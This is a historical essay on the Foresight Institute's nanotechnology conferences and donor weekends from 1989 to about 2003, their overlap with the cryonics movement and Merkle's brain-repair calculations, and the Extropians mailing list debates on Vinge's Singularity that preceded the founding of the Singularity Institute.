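# Foresight Institute gatherings and the first AI risk organisations, 1986 to 2019

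## What the Foresight Institute was and who came to its meetings

The Foresight Institute is an American non-profit that Eric Drexler, an engineer, and Christine Peterson founded in 1986 to prepare for molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of products atom by atom with programmable molecular machines. It ran technical conferences from 1989, and a few years later began holding weekend meetings for its donors, mostly in and around Palo Alto, California. The weekends also attracted people who planned to have their bodies frozen after death in the hope of revival, people who wanted to bet on scientific questions, and people who expected machines to overtake human intelligence within a few decades. Some of this last group started the first organisations concerned with the risks of advanced AI. It is an open question how much those organisations owed to Foresight's weekends, and how much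 to the mailing lists where many of the same people were already arguing.

### Founding and purpose

Drexler and Peterson set up the Foresight Institute in the spring of 1986 to advance the themes of Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*, which came out at the same time, according to *Part I*, the opening chapter of the institute's own history. The institute's website now names the two of them as founders, but James C. Bennett also has some claim. He sat with them on a three-person board of directors in October 1988, according to the masthead of the institute's newsletter, *Foresight Update No 4* (1988), and the institute billed him as a co-founder in a later meeting programme. The 1988 newsletter gave the institute's goal as "preparing for future technologies". The institute's advisers already included Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI research.

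The technology did not exist, but Drexler first argued from biology that it could, since living cells already contain molecular machines that build complicated things. In a 1981 paper he proposed that engineers redesign proteins to hold reactive molecules in exact positions, use the result to build better machines, and repeat this over several generations. This would eventually lead to the "assembler", a microscopic device able to build almost any structure that the laws of nature allow. Drexler called an assembler that could copy itself a replicator. He added arguments from physics and chemistry in his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), and later replaced the idea of swarming assemblers with that of a desktop factory about the size of a microwave oven.

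In a talk to members in October 1994, reported in Vetter (1994), *10/21/94 Foresight Gathering*, Drexler explained why such a factory could make large objects quickly. A robot arm needs about a second to assemble something the size of a bread box from two parts, each half the size. Smaller arms make each of those parts from two smaller ones, at least as fast. After a hundred halvings, the parts are $2^{100}$ small molecules. All the joins at one stage happen in parallel, so the whole object takes about a hundred stages of a second or less, which is under two minutes. Vetter admitted that this simplifies a great deal.

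If it worked, goods would be cheap and clean to make, spaceflight would be affordable, and machines smaller than a cell could repair diseased or ageing tissue. Drexler expected artificial intelligence to do much of the design work, so AI was part of Foresight's founding vision, mainly as a tool for engineers. He left open whether AI systems would be conscious.

The same abilities frightened their advocates. In a passage of *Engines* reprinted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Drexler imagined artificial "bacteria" that outbreed the real ones and turn the biosphere to dust within days. "We cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers," he wrote. This became known as the "gray goo" problem. The founders worried more about weapons. *Unbounding the Future*, which Drexler and Peterson wrote with Gayle Pergamit in 1991, describes accidents as manageable and, in the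 chapter *Limits and Downsides*, calls deliberate abuse the far greater problem. Foresight's history also names arms races and oppressive governments as concerns.

Drexler argued that commercial and military competition would drive work on nanotechnology forward despite any ban, and that a local prohibition would only push it underground or abroad. He preferred sealed laboratories for dangerous experiments, factories that could make only approved products, and open development by a large consortium, so that fewer people would suspect a secret weapons programme. At the 1994 meeting, according to Vetter's notes, he said that anyone counting on nanotechnology should allow twenty years for it, while anyone afraid that a competitor would get there first should allow ten. Writers on AI risk later argued in much the same way that people needed to prepare early because nobody could stop the technology.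 The similarity is a reason to look for a connection, though people who fear a powerful technology could easily reach that argument independently.

The gray goo scenario did the institute some harm. Many scientists did not want to be blamed for building a danger they considered impossible, and this put them off Drexler's whole proposal. In June 2004, Drexler and Chris Phoenix published a paper arguing that molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines, as *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reported.

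### Conferences, Gatherings and Vision Weekends

Who could attend a Foresight meeting, and what they could repeat afterwards, depended on the kind of meeting. The technical conferences were for research, and the institute published proceedings from several of them. The first, in Palo Alto in October 1989, had 150 invited participants from three continents, according to the institute's anniversary article *1989*. Most talks dealt with proteins, microscopes and molecular electronics, but Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist, spoke on controlling self-replicating systems and Greg Fahy of the American Red Cross on extending life. The second, in November 1991, was also by invitation. In November 1992 Foresight admitted a wider public of entrepreneurs, policymakers, students and investors. It held seventeen more technical conferences between 1993 and 2014.

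Gatherings began after the 1992 conference and were for Senior Associates, members who pledged to donate at least $250 a year for five years. Over 70 of them came in October 1994. By May 1999 Foresight was planning for 200, and it had the same target a year later, according to the Foresight Institute's *Engines of Creation 2000* (2000). The early Gatherings ran alongside the technical conference in the autumn. Members disliked the clash, so Foresight's project manager, Elaine Tschorn, told them in a letter that the institute would try moving the Gatherings to the spring (*Archive of Announcements for May 2-4, 1997, Senior Associate Gathering*, 1997). In 1999 and 2000 Foresight held a second Gathering each year, on an autumn weekend. The informal 1997 weekend cost $95. Five years later the fee was $495, or $595 for late registration, and anyone who was not yet a Senior Associate had to sign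 up as one on the same form (Foresight Institute, 2002).

The organisers barred press coverage and tried to keep at least half of the weekend free for conversation, which they openly encouraged people to use for networking. In 1997 Peterson told members to bring a résumé if they wanted a new job. According to the Foresight Institute's programme, *Foresight Vision Weekend* (2003), newcomers that May could stand up on the first evening and say whether they wanted a job, a partner, a co-author, new ideas or money for a company.

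The institute renamed its members' weekend "Vision Weekend", apparently between April 2002, when it was still selling places at a "Spring 2002 Gathering", and 18 April 2003, when KurzweilAI (2003), a technology news site, advertised that year's meeting as the "Foresight Vision Weekend Annual Senior Associates Gathering". In its history the institute also calls the May 1999 meeting a Vision Weekend, but at the time it was billed as "Group Genius" Weekend. The Foresight Institute's *Vision Weekend* (2005) uses a new name for members, "Participating Members", but still calls the previous year's meeting a Gathering. In 2007 the institute opened registration to friends of the organisation as an experiment.

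### Who came

The nanotechnologists, who hosted the meetings, wanted to show by calculation and computer modelling that molecular machines would work, and then to build some. Merkle, who led a computational nanotechnology project at Xerox's Palo Alto research centre, told the 1994 Gathering that four molecular tools might be enough to build almost any rigid structure of carbon and hydrogen.

Cryonics means preserving people at very low temperature after legal death in the hope that future technology can revive them, and cryonicists saw Drexler's cell-repair machines as that technology. Foresight was open to them, and Peterson herself has had arrangements with the Alcor Life Extension Foundation, a cryonics organisation, since the mid-1980s.

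Advocates of prediction markets wanted people to trade coupons that pay out if a claim proves true. The economist Robin Hanson named the scheme "idea futures", and Foresight's *Program 1999 Fall Foresight Weekend* (1999) scheduled a demonstration of such a market. A year later Tom W. Bell, a law professor and that weekend's master of ceremonies, was scheduled to argue for idea futures in the Foresight Institute's *2000 Fall Foresight Gathering* (2000).

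Singularitarians worked to bring about the Singularity or to make it go well. The Singularity is the expected point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future hard to predict. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young, self-taught writer on AI, was the Singularitarian who mattered most for what followed. By April 2002 the subject had a following well beyond his circle. *Singularity is a major focus of Foresight SIGs* (Angelica, 2002) announced three discussion groups on it at that month's Gathering, one of them led by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The emphasis had been different in 1994. Drexler described the singularity to members that year, when someone asked whether nanotechnology would arrive in their lifetimes, but he brought up AI as a contrast. In his view, AI researchers had yet to work out what intelligence is, whereas nanotechnology needed only engineering.

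The groups overlapped, as Peterson's own case shows, and a person could belong to all four.

### The Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky's organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), began in 2000 with the aim of building superhuman AI, but became the main early organisation devoted to the risks of advanced AI. In their programme for September 2000, Foresight's organisers said that Yudkowsky thought the world needed machine intelligence at once and had "a plan for making it happen sooner". In May 2003 they announced a talk in which he would describe a major risk from the sudden jump in computing power that nanotechnology would bring, and sketch a way to avoid it. The organisers wrote both blurbs to interest their members, not to state the Singularity Institute's policy. Together the blurbs suggest a change of emphasis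 in under three years, and conversations at Foresight's meetings are one of several possible causes.

### What would count as influence

Through a meeting, people can get to know others they would not otherwise have met, recruit staff, raise money, or change their views. Each of these effects needs its own evidence.

The best evidence that a Foresight meeting introduced two people is a statement by one of them about where they met, together with the absence of any earlier correspondence. Earlier correspondence matters here because many transhumanists and cryonicists had spent the 1990s arguing on the Extropians mailing list, and two people who had emailed each other for years before meeting in Palo Alto did not need Foresight to find each other. A claim of recruitment requires a dated appointment and a statement by the recruit or the employer that the meeting led to it. A claim that a meeting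 led to a donation requires a record of the gift and the donor's reasons for making it.

The nanotechnologists certainly discussed jobs and investment at the meetings. Steven Vetter, who wrote the 1994 report, used his own talk that day to invite proposals for his seed-capital firm. The organisers mentioned in the 2003 programme that some Senior Associates had invested in or worked with Libraria, a chemistry software company whose president was also a member. It is unclear, though, whether the investors found the company at a Gathering. Showing that the Singularity Institute found money or staff at the meetings would take at least one dated example of a donor or an employee.

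A meeting's influence on ideas is harder to show. It requires a text from before the meeting, another from after it, and some reason to attribute the difference between them to the meeting rather than to anything else the author had heard or read in the meantime. *Bangs, Whimpers, Shrieks, and Crunches* (2015), an entry on the website of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, records a talk at the April 2001 Gathering on "How Things Could Go Horribly Wrong". The entry is good evidence that catastrophe was a topic at Foresight by then, but it is no evidence that the members changed their minds or that the speaker learned anything from them.

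Most of the record consists of programmes, which show only what Foresight planned. It headed the one for September 2000 "subject to many changes at any time" and marked Minsky "PROBABLE", so readers today cannot tell whether he came. In 1997 the organisers warned members that they redesigned these weekends during the event. Even an accurate programme would omit the paying audience and the unscheduled half of the weekend, when people were most likely to make acquaintances and offer each other work. The institute's later lists of names are imprecise too. In 2007 it advertised Peter Thiel, Sergey Brin and Vernor Vinge among past participants but did not say who came in which year.

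An attendee's report is stronger evidence because the writer was in the room and wrote afterwards. Vetter gives a headcount and records Drexler's answers to questions. He also reports that Drexler asked which members had children under five and pointed out that those children would reach puberty and the singularity at the same time. But Vetter acknowledged that he also relied on another member's notes, and he missed one of the two parallel sessions that ended the day. That session covered, among other things, what members could personally do for the cause, so it was a likely place to find signs of recruitment.

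Reports like his are scarce because by 1997 the weekends were off the record. The rule loosened a little in 2002. Dan Gillmor, a newspaper columnist and Senior Associate, posted notes on several of that April's talks, and the institute collected them in *Coverage of Foresight Gathering focuses on Kurzweil Stock debate*. The Foresight Institute (2002) also released recordings of selected talks for the first time since the Gatherings began.

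## Nanotechnology conferences and the cryonics movement, 1986 to 1999

Cryonicists had the most personal reason of anyone at Foresight's meetings to hope that Drexler was right. By 1990 Americans had been freezing the dead for more than twenty years. Cryonicists counted on future doctors to undo the damage, but until Drexler's book they had only a vague idea of the tools those doctors would use. A chemist could spend a career on molecular machines without needing to think about cryonics, and might well prefer that her colleagues never mentioned it.

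### Why cryonics needed molecular machines

Drexler gave a chapter of *Engines of Creation*, "A Door to the Future", to what he called biostasis, which means stopping a patient's metabolism in a way that later medicine can reverse. Whether a present technique counts as biostasis therefore depends on what future doctors will be able to undo. "The procedure has two parts, of which we must master only one," Drexler wrote. People today have to preserve the patient, and others, perhaps a century later, have to do the repairs. He argued that nobody could say how good the preservation had to be until cell repair machines became a clear prospect. With such machines, the tissue only has to keep enough of its structure for them to work from.

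Cryonicists quickly took up nanotechnology. The Alcor Life Extension Foundation, then based in Riverside, California, published a long article on cell repair and a speculative account of a patient's recovery in the July 1988 issue of its magazine, *Cryonics*. By the January 1994 issue, Alcor was defining cryonics itself in terms of future repair devices smaller than a cell.

Ralph Merkle, a Xerox computer scientist who often spoke at Foresight meetings, quantified the argument. His paper "Molecular Repair of the Brain" took up 24 pages of Alcor's *Cryonics* (October 1989). The editors warned that the paper "isn't for everyone" but believed it was the first detailed look at the computing that repair would require. Merkle published a short version, *The Technical Feasibility of Cryonics* (1992), in *Medical Hypotheses*, and a revised full version two years later.

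Merkle (1994) began the revised paper with the damage that freezing does to tissue. When tissue freezes slowly, ice forms between the cells, the remaining liquid becomes more concentrated, and osmosis draws water out of the cells, which shrink. At lower temperatures the tissue cracks. If too much of the water turns to ice, cell membranes fail. Merkle cited experiments in which brain tissue recovered some function after as much as 60 per cent of its liquid had frozen. Alcor pumped glycerol through its patients to limit ice formation, and Merkle calculated that the concentrations in several recent cases should keep the frozen share below 40 per cent, provided the glycerol reached the tissue.

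Damage also starts before freezing, as soon as blood stops flowing. Merkle relied on a study in which pathologists tried to preserve the brains of five patients within half an hour of clinical death. The fine structure of the cells was in excellent condition in two of them. Pressure inside the skull kept the preservative out of another two. In the fifth, disease had replaced about four-fifths of the brain tissue with a fluid-filled cavity, and Merkle accepted that freezing such a patient would achieve nothing.

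For the others, Merkle had to show that memory could survive. He quoted several neuroscientists who held that long-term memories consist of lasting physical changes in the synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. One estimate put the capacity of human long-term memory at only about $10^9$ bits. A brain has perhaps $10^{15}$ synapses, or around a million for every bit, so Merkle thought freezing was unlikely to erase every trace. He expected patients to lose their short-term memory.

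This led Merkle to a new criterion of death. Thomas Donaldson, a regular contributor to Alcor's magazine, had argued in *Prospects of a Cure for "Death"* (1990) that "death" is a name for conditions that current medicine cannot treat, so a patient considered dead in one period might not be in another. Merkle wanted a definition that would not change as medicine improved. On his "information-theoretic" criterion, a person is dead once the brain structures that hold memory and personality are so disrupted that nobody could restore them, even in principle. A computer that falls from a seventh-floor window stops working, but an engineer can still recover the data from its disk. Cremation destroys the brain structures beyond recovery, so a cremated person is dead by this criterion.

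Merkle then asked how many machines it would take to check and repair every molecule in a brain. He counted about $1.2\times10^{21}$ protein molecules and $2\times10^{23}$ lipids, the fatty molecules that make up membranes. A ribosome, the cell's own protein builder, needs about ten seconds for one protein. Merkle allowed ten times as long, to cover identifying the molecule, repairing it and moving it into place, and one second for a lipid, which is a hundred times lighter. The whole job comes to

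$$100\times(1.2\times10^{21}) + 1\times(2\times10^{23}) = 3.2\times10^{23}\ \text{machine-seconds}.$$

Doing that work in $10^8$ seconds, a little more than three years, would take $3.2\times10^{15}$ machines. He put the mass of each at between $10^9$ and $10^{10}$ atomic mass units, so together they would weigh between 5.3 and 53 grams, at most about 4 per cent of the brain's weight. The argument would still hold if the estimate were too low by a factor of 10,000, because half a tonne of machines could do the work outside the skull.

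Merkle described two ways of using repair machines on a frozen brain. In "on-board" repair, the machines travel through the blood vessels and work on the brain in place. In "off-board" repair, which he preferred because it was simpler to analyse, they repeatedly crack the brain into halves, scan each fresh surface, and record the type, position and orientation of every molecule. Merkle compared this method to fixing a broken carburettor by dismantling the entire car. The record would take about $10^{25}$ bits. A computer works out from it what the healthy tissue looked like, and the machines rebuild the brain to that plan. They could keep the original molecules in a "filing cabinet" for patients who wanted their own atoms.

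Merkle wanted to find one method, however clumsy, that known physics and chemistry allow, since future doctors could only improve on it. He did not expect anyone to use this one. His example of such reasoning was Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out around 1900 that multi-stage rockets could reach the Moon, without knowing who would build them or when.

### Where the argument was weak

Some of the early criticism appeared in Alcor's own magazine, *Cryonics*. In the January 1990 issue, Donaldson called molecular repair a red herring. He argued that freezing and lack of oxygen injure cells, and that a machine could repair every molecule and still leave a cell that does not work. He also thought that talk of tiny computers inside tiny robots meant little until someone specified what they were to compute. Brain cells are connected to one another, so machines working on a trillion of them at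 once would have to coordinate. The off-board method partly addresses the coordination problem, because one large computation covers the whole brain before any rebuilding starts.

Greg Fahy, who specialised in freezing organs, also wrote a critique. Alcor published it over two issues as *Molecular Repair of the Brain* (1991), with a reply by Merkle. Fahy opened by calling the original paper "impressive and seminal".

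Merkle's arithmetic shows that if the machines exist, their number and weight are no obstacle. It does much less to show that a computer could infer the healthy brain from the damaged one, which matters most to the patient. For that he relied heavily on computing power, reckoning that energy costing under $10,000 would one day power $10^{37}$ logic operations, roughly what ten trillion human brains could do in three years. But as Donaldson put it, no amount of computation can bring back someone who has been obliterated. Merkle claimed only that the evidence "supports but does not prove" that a brain keeps the necessary information for a few hours without blood. The decisive test would be to freeze people and see whether later doctors revive them, but the result would come too late for anyone dying in 1994.

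The machines have not been built either. In *Revival of Alcor Patients* (2018), Merkle wrote that cryonicists would probably have to play a major part in developing them. By then he had added uploading to his list of routes to revival, alongside repair in place and rebuilding from a scan. Uploading means copying the structure of a particular brain into a computer so that the mind runs there.

### The technical conferences, 1989 to 1999

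Merkle's brain paper came out in the same month as Foresight's first conference, which he had helped to organise. In July 1989 he announced the conference to an internet discussion group, in *First Foresight Conference on Nanotechnology* (1989). He also recruited speakers and sponsors, according to Foresight's anniversary account. Stanford University's computer science department hosted the conference. Ten days before the opening on 27 October, the Loma Prieta earthquake struck the Bay Area, and the organisers moved the sessions to a hotel in Palo Alto.

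Merkle reported on the weekend for Alcor's readers in the same issue as Donaldson's criticism. Saturday's talks covered laboratory work. Tracy Handel of the chemical company Du Pont described a protein her group had designed from scratch, and John Foster of IBM described pinning single molecules to a surface. Drexler presented a design for a robot arm less than a thousandth of a millimetre long that could hold its tip steady to within 0.04 nanometres. The participants learned that the field was further along than Drexler had predicted in 1986 but still an unknown number of decades from its goal.

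On the Sunday, the speakers discussed the consequences of nanotechnology. Lester Milbrath, who directed a research programme on environment and society, worried that its promise would make politicians complacent about pollution. Merkle argued that self-replicating machines could be made too inflexible to survive in the wild, though he still wanted regulation to stop irresponsible people from adding dangerous abilities. The economist Gordon Tullock thought that technical progress hurts some individuals but benefits society overall.

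Fahy spoke that afternoon too. Foresight's programme, *The First Foresight Conference on Nanotechnology*, listed him as the leader of a project on organ cryopreservation, so he was the speaker most likely to mention cryonics. According to Merkle, he talked about ageing and the prospect of more decades of healthy life. Foresight's anniversary article says he raised "radical life extension", which is stronger than anything Merkle reported. Merkle did not mention cryonics in his report, although many of its readers had arranged to be frozen and would have been glad to hear that a scientist had taken the idea seriously. The omission suggests that nobody raised cryonics on stage, but Merkle also wrote up the conference for Foresight's newsletter and may have reused the text. His report also covers only the talks, and attendees could have discussed cryonics over dinner.

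The second conference took place from 7 to 9 November 1991. Foresight sponsored it jointly with Stanford's materials science department and a research centre at the University of Tokyo. Foresight's announcement, *Nanotechnology Conference* (1991), gave the theme as "Toward Molecular Control". Cryonicists followed these events closely, and Alcor's *Cryonics* (1993) carried a review of the November 1992 meeting. Some attendees also regularly went to conferences on artificial life, virtual reality and computer hacking.

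Participants at the 1992 meeting suggested a prize for research leading towards nanotechnology, and the Foresight Institute awarded the first one a year later to Charles Musgrave, a student of the Caltech chemist William Goddard. Musgrave had calculated how a molecular tool could remove a single hydrogen atom from a surface. This work could support a career in materials science, but it also appears in Merkle's paper on repairing the brains of cryonics patients.

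By the end of the decade the conferences had become respectable. The physicist Steven Chu, who had won a Nobel Prize the year before, gave the keynote in November 1998, and MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) described the meeting as a breakthrough after years of struggling for mainstream researchers' respect. Sun Microsystems and the Ford Motor Company were among the sponsors, and the conference ran together with a forum funded by the US National Science Foundation, according to a trade report, *6th Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology*. The Foresight Institute invited Richard Smalley, another Nobel laureate, and the Harvard chemist George Whitesides to the seventh conference. Merkle, who had moved to the nanotechnology company Zyvex, was on the same list of speakers.

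### People in both movements

Merkle is the clearest case of overlap. According to his web page, he and his wife joined Alcor in 1989. That same year, he recruited speakers for Foresight and published his paper on repairing frozen brains. He has been an Alcor director since 21 May 1998. Peterson's arrangements with Alcor are older, dating from the mid-1980s.

The evidence is weaker for most others. A comic poem by J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who later became a Senior Associate, appeared in the June 1989 issue of Alcor's magazine, *Cryonics*. The poem, about a visit from "Saint Assembler", suggests contact with the movement, but Hall could have written it without wishing to be frozen. Similarly, Fahy spoke for Foresight and wrote for Alcor's magazine, but neither makes him a cryonicist.

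Keith Henson sat on Alcor's board in early 1993 and wrote a column on future technology for its magazine, while Tanya L. Jones wrote its report on research and training. Their work in cryonics does not establish that either had a role at Foresight, and the first name "Tanya" under an item on the Foresight Institute's news site is not enough to identify Jones. Marvin Minsky had ties to both movements. He advised Foresight and wrote the foreword to *Engines of Creation*, which he called the best attempt so far to prepare people for what they might become through new technologies. He also served on Alcor's scientific advisory board and signed a scientists' open letter supporting cryonics.

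Fred Chamberlain was openly involved in both groups. Shortly before the May 2000 Gathering, he announced on Foresight's news site, in *Waking up from Cryostasis*, that Alcor's website now carried a short story about patients revived by nanotechnology. He had asked for comments from people who would be at the Gathering "or should be", and reported that a flurry of email had followed. The story first appeared in November 1988, and Chamberlain described it as one of the earliest inspired by Drexler's book.

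The cryonicists' argument for cell repair did not depend on the Foresight meetings. They got the central idea from a book and developed it in a magazine. Alcor was printing articles on cell repair in the summer of 1988, and Merkle had finished his paper before the first conference opened. The conferences may have introduced cryonicists to working chemists, and the weekends certainly gave them company.

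### Did Foresight keep its distance?

Cryonics was apparently absent from the technical stage. The 1989 programme covered ageing, economics and pollution, but not cryonics. Drexler's *Engines of Creation* has a chapter on biostasis. *Unbounding the Future*, which he and colleagues published in 1991, has a chapter on nanomedicine, but none of its chapter titles refers to biostasis. The missing title is weak evidence by itself, since the book may cover the subject under another heading.

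Foresight had good reasons to be careful. *Nanotechnology Critique* (1990), an article in *Whole Earth Review*, referred to "today's cult of Nanotechnology" and compared Drexler's book to a manifesto. In December 1989 a California judge refused to stop the local district attorney from prosecuting Alcor's staff for practising medicine without a licence, two years after they had removed and frozen the head of an elderly woman, Dora Kent. Foresight was a young institute that wanted chemists from Du Pont and IBM to speak at its events, and it would not have gained by having Alcor speak there too.

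Merkle understood the danger of a bad image, at least for cryonics. In the same January 1990 issue, Alcor printed his long letter of protest against Saul Kent, a fellow member who had written that cryonicists wanted to "overthrow the species". Merkle had no such desire. Alcor had only 150 members signed up for freezing, far too few to change history, and he pointed out that frozen patients need a society stable enough to deliver liquid nitrogen without interruption. "Frightened people can do foolish things," he warned. The letter shows that one of the organisers of Foresight's conferences thought hard about how outsiders would see his more unusual beliefs, but it was about Alcor and does not prove that he kept cryonics out of those conferences.

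The conferences were about laboratory methods, and cryonicists had no repair experiments to report. A programme committee might have left cryonics out for that reason alone, even if it had no worries about its reputation.

Outside its technical conferences, Foresight discussed cryonics openly. Under the heading *medical cryostasis*, its website quotes a passage from Robert Freitas's book *Nanomedicine* in which he describes cryonics as an experimental procedure and considers it likely that future medicine will reverse freezing injury. Foresight's blog later covered cryonics too, for instance in *IEEE Spectrum looks at cryonics*. Outsiders continued to notice the connection. When Merkle and Freitas took part in an Alcor conference in 2002, a chip industry trade magazine headed its report *Cryonics conference brings out nanotech's extreme optimists*.

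### The weekend of September 1999

The Foresight Institute's members' weekends put less weight on respectability. A typical one was planned for 17 to 19 September 1999 at a hotel in Redwood City. The organisers aimed, as usual, to leave half of the time free, and scheduled fewer than ten hours of talks over about twenty-five hours, excluding nights. Anyone bored by a talk could go to the "schmooze room", which was open throughout for demonstrations and dealmaking.

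The weekend was to start on Friday evening with a reception and an optional "Who's Who" meeting, with Drexler and Merkle as hosts. Foresight had once reserved the meeting for new members, but gave up because existing members sneaked in. On Saturday a bus would take everyone to a member's house in Atherton for sushi by the pool, and at ten in the evening an open microphone would let anybody address the group for a few minutes. On Sunday morning members were to pick a topic, discuss it on a two-mile walk around a lagoon, and report back in the afternoon.

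The official theme was openness, and many of the talks were about software and the internet. Brian Behlendorf was to explain how volunteers had built the Apache web server, and the law professor Tom Bell was to question copyright. Merkle's talk was about who was doing real work in nanotechnology and whether members could find jobs there or invest. The speaker on AI was Doug Lenat, who had spent fifteen years teaching a computer program called Cyc common sense, the things that everybody knows. His project was very different from the superhuman machines that Singularitarians expected. Members could also try an idea futures market, one of the "toys" available on Saturday afternoon.

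In a half-hour session on safety on Sunday, Neil Jacobstein of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, Foresight's sister organisation, was to ask members for comments on draft guidelines for developing nanotechnology safely. The two organisations had held a workshop in Monterey in February to draft them. The organisers wanted to make the work safer "without slowing it down". They also said they were acting partly because somebody else would otherwise produce guidelines, which Foresight's members would probably dislike.

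Cryonics was not on the programme. The closest talks were by the biochemist Bruce Ames, on delaying ageing with vitamins and minerals, and by Gregory Stock of the University of California, Los Angeles, on where medicine was heading. Merkle, who was scheduled to welcome the newcomers on Friday evening, had by then been an Alcor director for sixteen months, so anyone curious about cryonics could have asked him there. Eight months later Foresight dedicated a session to life extension.

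## The mailing lists on which the Singularity Institute was planned

The Extropy Institute ran the Extropians mailing list for transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human limits. Subscribers discussed many of the same subjects as Foresight's members, and some belonged to both groups. Foresight's members met once or twice a year, while subscribers to the list could argue every day. On 1 January 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky posted a document to this list and two others, proposing an institute for building superhuman AI.

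### Joining and arguing on the Extropians list

The list had run continuously since 1991, as Max More (2000), the Extropy Institute's president, told subscribers in *What is appropriate to the Extropians email list*. It was private at first. Subscribers had to belong to the institute or pay a fee, and most already knew each other, according to Burch (1998) in *META: List Principles, Guidelines and Procedures*. Around mid-1995 the institute changed its software and dropped the fee, and strangers began to join. Membership of the institute itself still cost Americans $40 in 1996, far less than a Senior Associate's pledge to Foresight, and the list required no travel.

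New subscribers received an information file, which the list's manager reposted in October 1996 (McFadzean, in *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe*). Its topics included cryonics, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence and the economics of accelerating change. The reading list contained two of Drexler's books, an Alcor handbook on cryonics and *Mind Children* by the roboticist Hans Moravec, so newcomers could learn about Drexler's ideas without attending a Foresight meeting. The mailing list was not for "debating the basics", and anyone who argued for socialised medicine, or for dying a natural death at sixty, could expect other subscribers to refute and then ignore them.

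The list had its own legal code, which banned fights. The administrator acted as judge and an adjudicator heard appeals. Even replying to an insult to defend one's honour counted as a new offence. Burch's shorter rules of August 1998 required complainants to certify that they had first tried to settle the matter privately, and allowed the institute to expel anyone without notice.

The institute kept changing how open the list was. On 29 May 1998, in *META: Extropians list to become two lists*, More announced one list for everybody, where people could argue about the basics after all, and another for paying members. He added that he was about to leave for "the Foresight Institute meeting" and would not see his email until late on Sunday. This is good evidence of overlap, because More was describing his own plans on the day he travelled. In November 2000, in *Re: Extropians Mailing List --Approval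 Procedure*, he defended a new approval procedure for subscribers. It still let people post under a pseudonym if one or two of the institute's officials knew who they were.

The *Extropians* archive index for August 2000 lists 1,633 messages, more than fifty a day. That month's subjects included uploading and the paths to nanotechnology, but also gun laws, copyright, the safety of tofu and whether Yudkowsky should change his name. The list was a good place to find clever people, but getting them to work on a single project there was difficult.

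Several people who later wrote about AI risk took part. In a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter, More named Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) counts Yudkowsky and the Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg among the most active participants around 2000. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* takes a longer list of members from Wikipedia, which adds Drexler, Minsky and Hanson. That list gives no dates, and some of the members may never have posted.

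### The Vinge discussion of September 1998

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, had been speaking about the Singularity since the 1980s. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Robin Hanson (1998) wrote that conversations about it wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly, so he had invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did so, and Vinge replied to them. From 6 to 20 September, anyone could join a discussion on the Extropians list.

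Hanson published the full list of people he had invited. It included Drexler, Minsky, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Moravec, the physicist Freeman Dyson, the statistician I. J. Good, and Gayle Pergamit, Drexler and Peterson's co-author. The discussion did not require anyone to attend a Foresight weekend, so Yudkowsky, who turned nineteen during it, could take part without paying for a flight to California.

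An email invitation, like a printed programme, does not prove that someone took part. Vinge, Hanson and Yudkowsky all wrote to the list during those two weeks, and Bostrom sent a comment that Vinge answered. Drexler and Minsky wrote none of the fifteen posts in the published selection (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998).

The main dispute was about speed. Vinge had suggested that once machines could run simulations faster than a human brain can, progress would speed up so much that it would look vertical to people used to the human pace. Hanson took this to mean that progress rises with the speed of the processors involved, and offered two objections from economic history. Growth had accelerated enormously over the hundred thousand years up to about a century ago, though human brains ran at the same speed throughout. Since then, computers had become vastly faster, but growth had not increased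 much.

Hal Finney, a programmer, replied that there might be a threshold. Computers might still contribute too little to matter, but in a few decades they would supply most of the world's combined human and machine thinking power. If their problem-solving methods were also as good as people's, the ability to solve problems could grow by a factor of thousands or millions. Hanson was willing to assume all this for the sake of argument. Hanson argued that even if total computing power determined growth, and kept increasing at its present rate after it came to dominate the economy, output would double about every two years, or grow by about 41 per cent a year. This would be extraordinary, but he was not sure it was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

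Finney also wondered whether laboratories would produce ideas faster than society could absorb them, so that some people would race ahead while others held back. Hanson answered that this had long been normal, and that there had always been more ideas than anyone could put into practice.

Yudkowsky expected sudden change for a different reason. By Hanson's account, he thought AI would advance through a few big insights. Hanson thought the history of AI pointed to many small ones, which take years of reading and experience to accumulate. A small group could build a superhuman machine before anyone else came close if a few insights are enough, but it has little chance of getting far ahead if progress needs millions of small ones. Hanson broke off the argument to keep everyone on Vinge's version of the Singularity, but he and Yudkowsky resumed it on a shared blog a decade later.

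The participants also disagreed about whether people could know anything about the world after the Singularity. They often said that humans would understand superhuman minds as poorly as insects understand humans. Finney pointed out that insects cope with humans fairly well. A butterfly avoids large animals, including people, and lice and cockroaches have benefited from living with humans. Humans might likewise predict a few simple things about their successors. Damien Sullivan, another subscriber, thought that the Singularity had in a sense already happened, because a company can build a Boeing 747 even though no single person fully understands one.

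Bostrom raised the issue that mattered most for later work on AI risk. If nobody could know anything about the world after the Singularity, he argued, nobody would have a reason to try to make it go well. He thought people could know something, because the makers of a superintelligence could influence its values, and it would then shape the world according to those values. Intelligence alone would not make it abandon them for a worthier goal, but a serious mistake could leave it with values that nobody had intended. He saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe into park benches, except that it was hard to imagine why anyone would build one. He made this argument in 1998, more than two years before the Foresight talk on how things could go horribly wrong.

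On 16 September Vinge reduced his position to two claims, that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years' technical progress and that it would bring kinds of progress people would find harder to understand than past advances. He regarded everything else as speculation, though he enjoyed it. He thought the most likely outcome was a "very hard takeoff", meaning a sudden change, through large numbers of small connected machines. The next most likely was no Singularity, because programmers would never learn to manage complexity. Slower routes, such as using computers to amplify human intelligence, came third.

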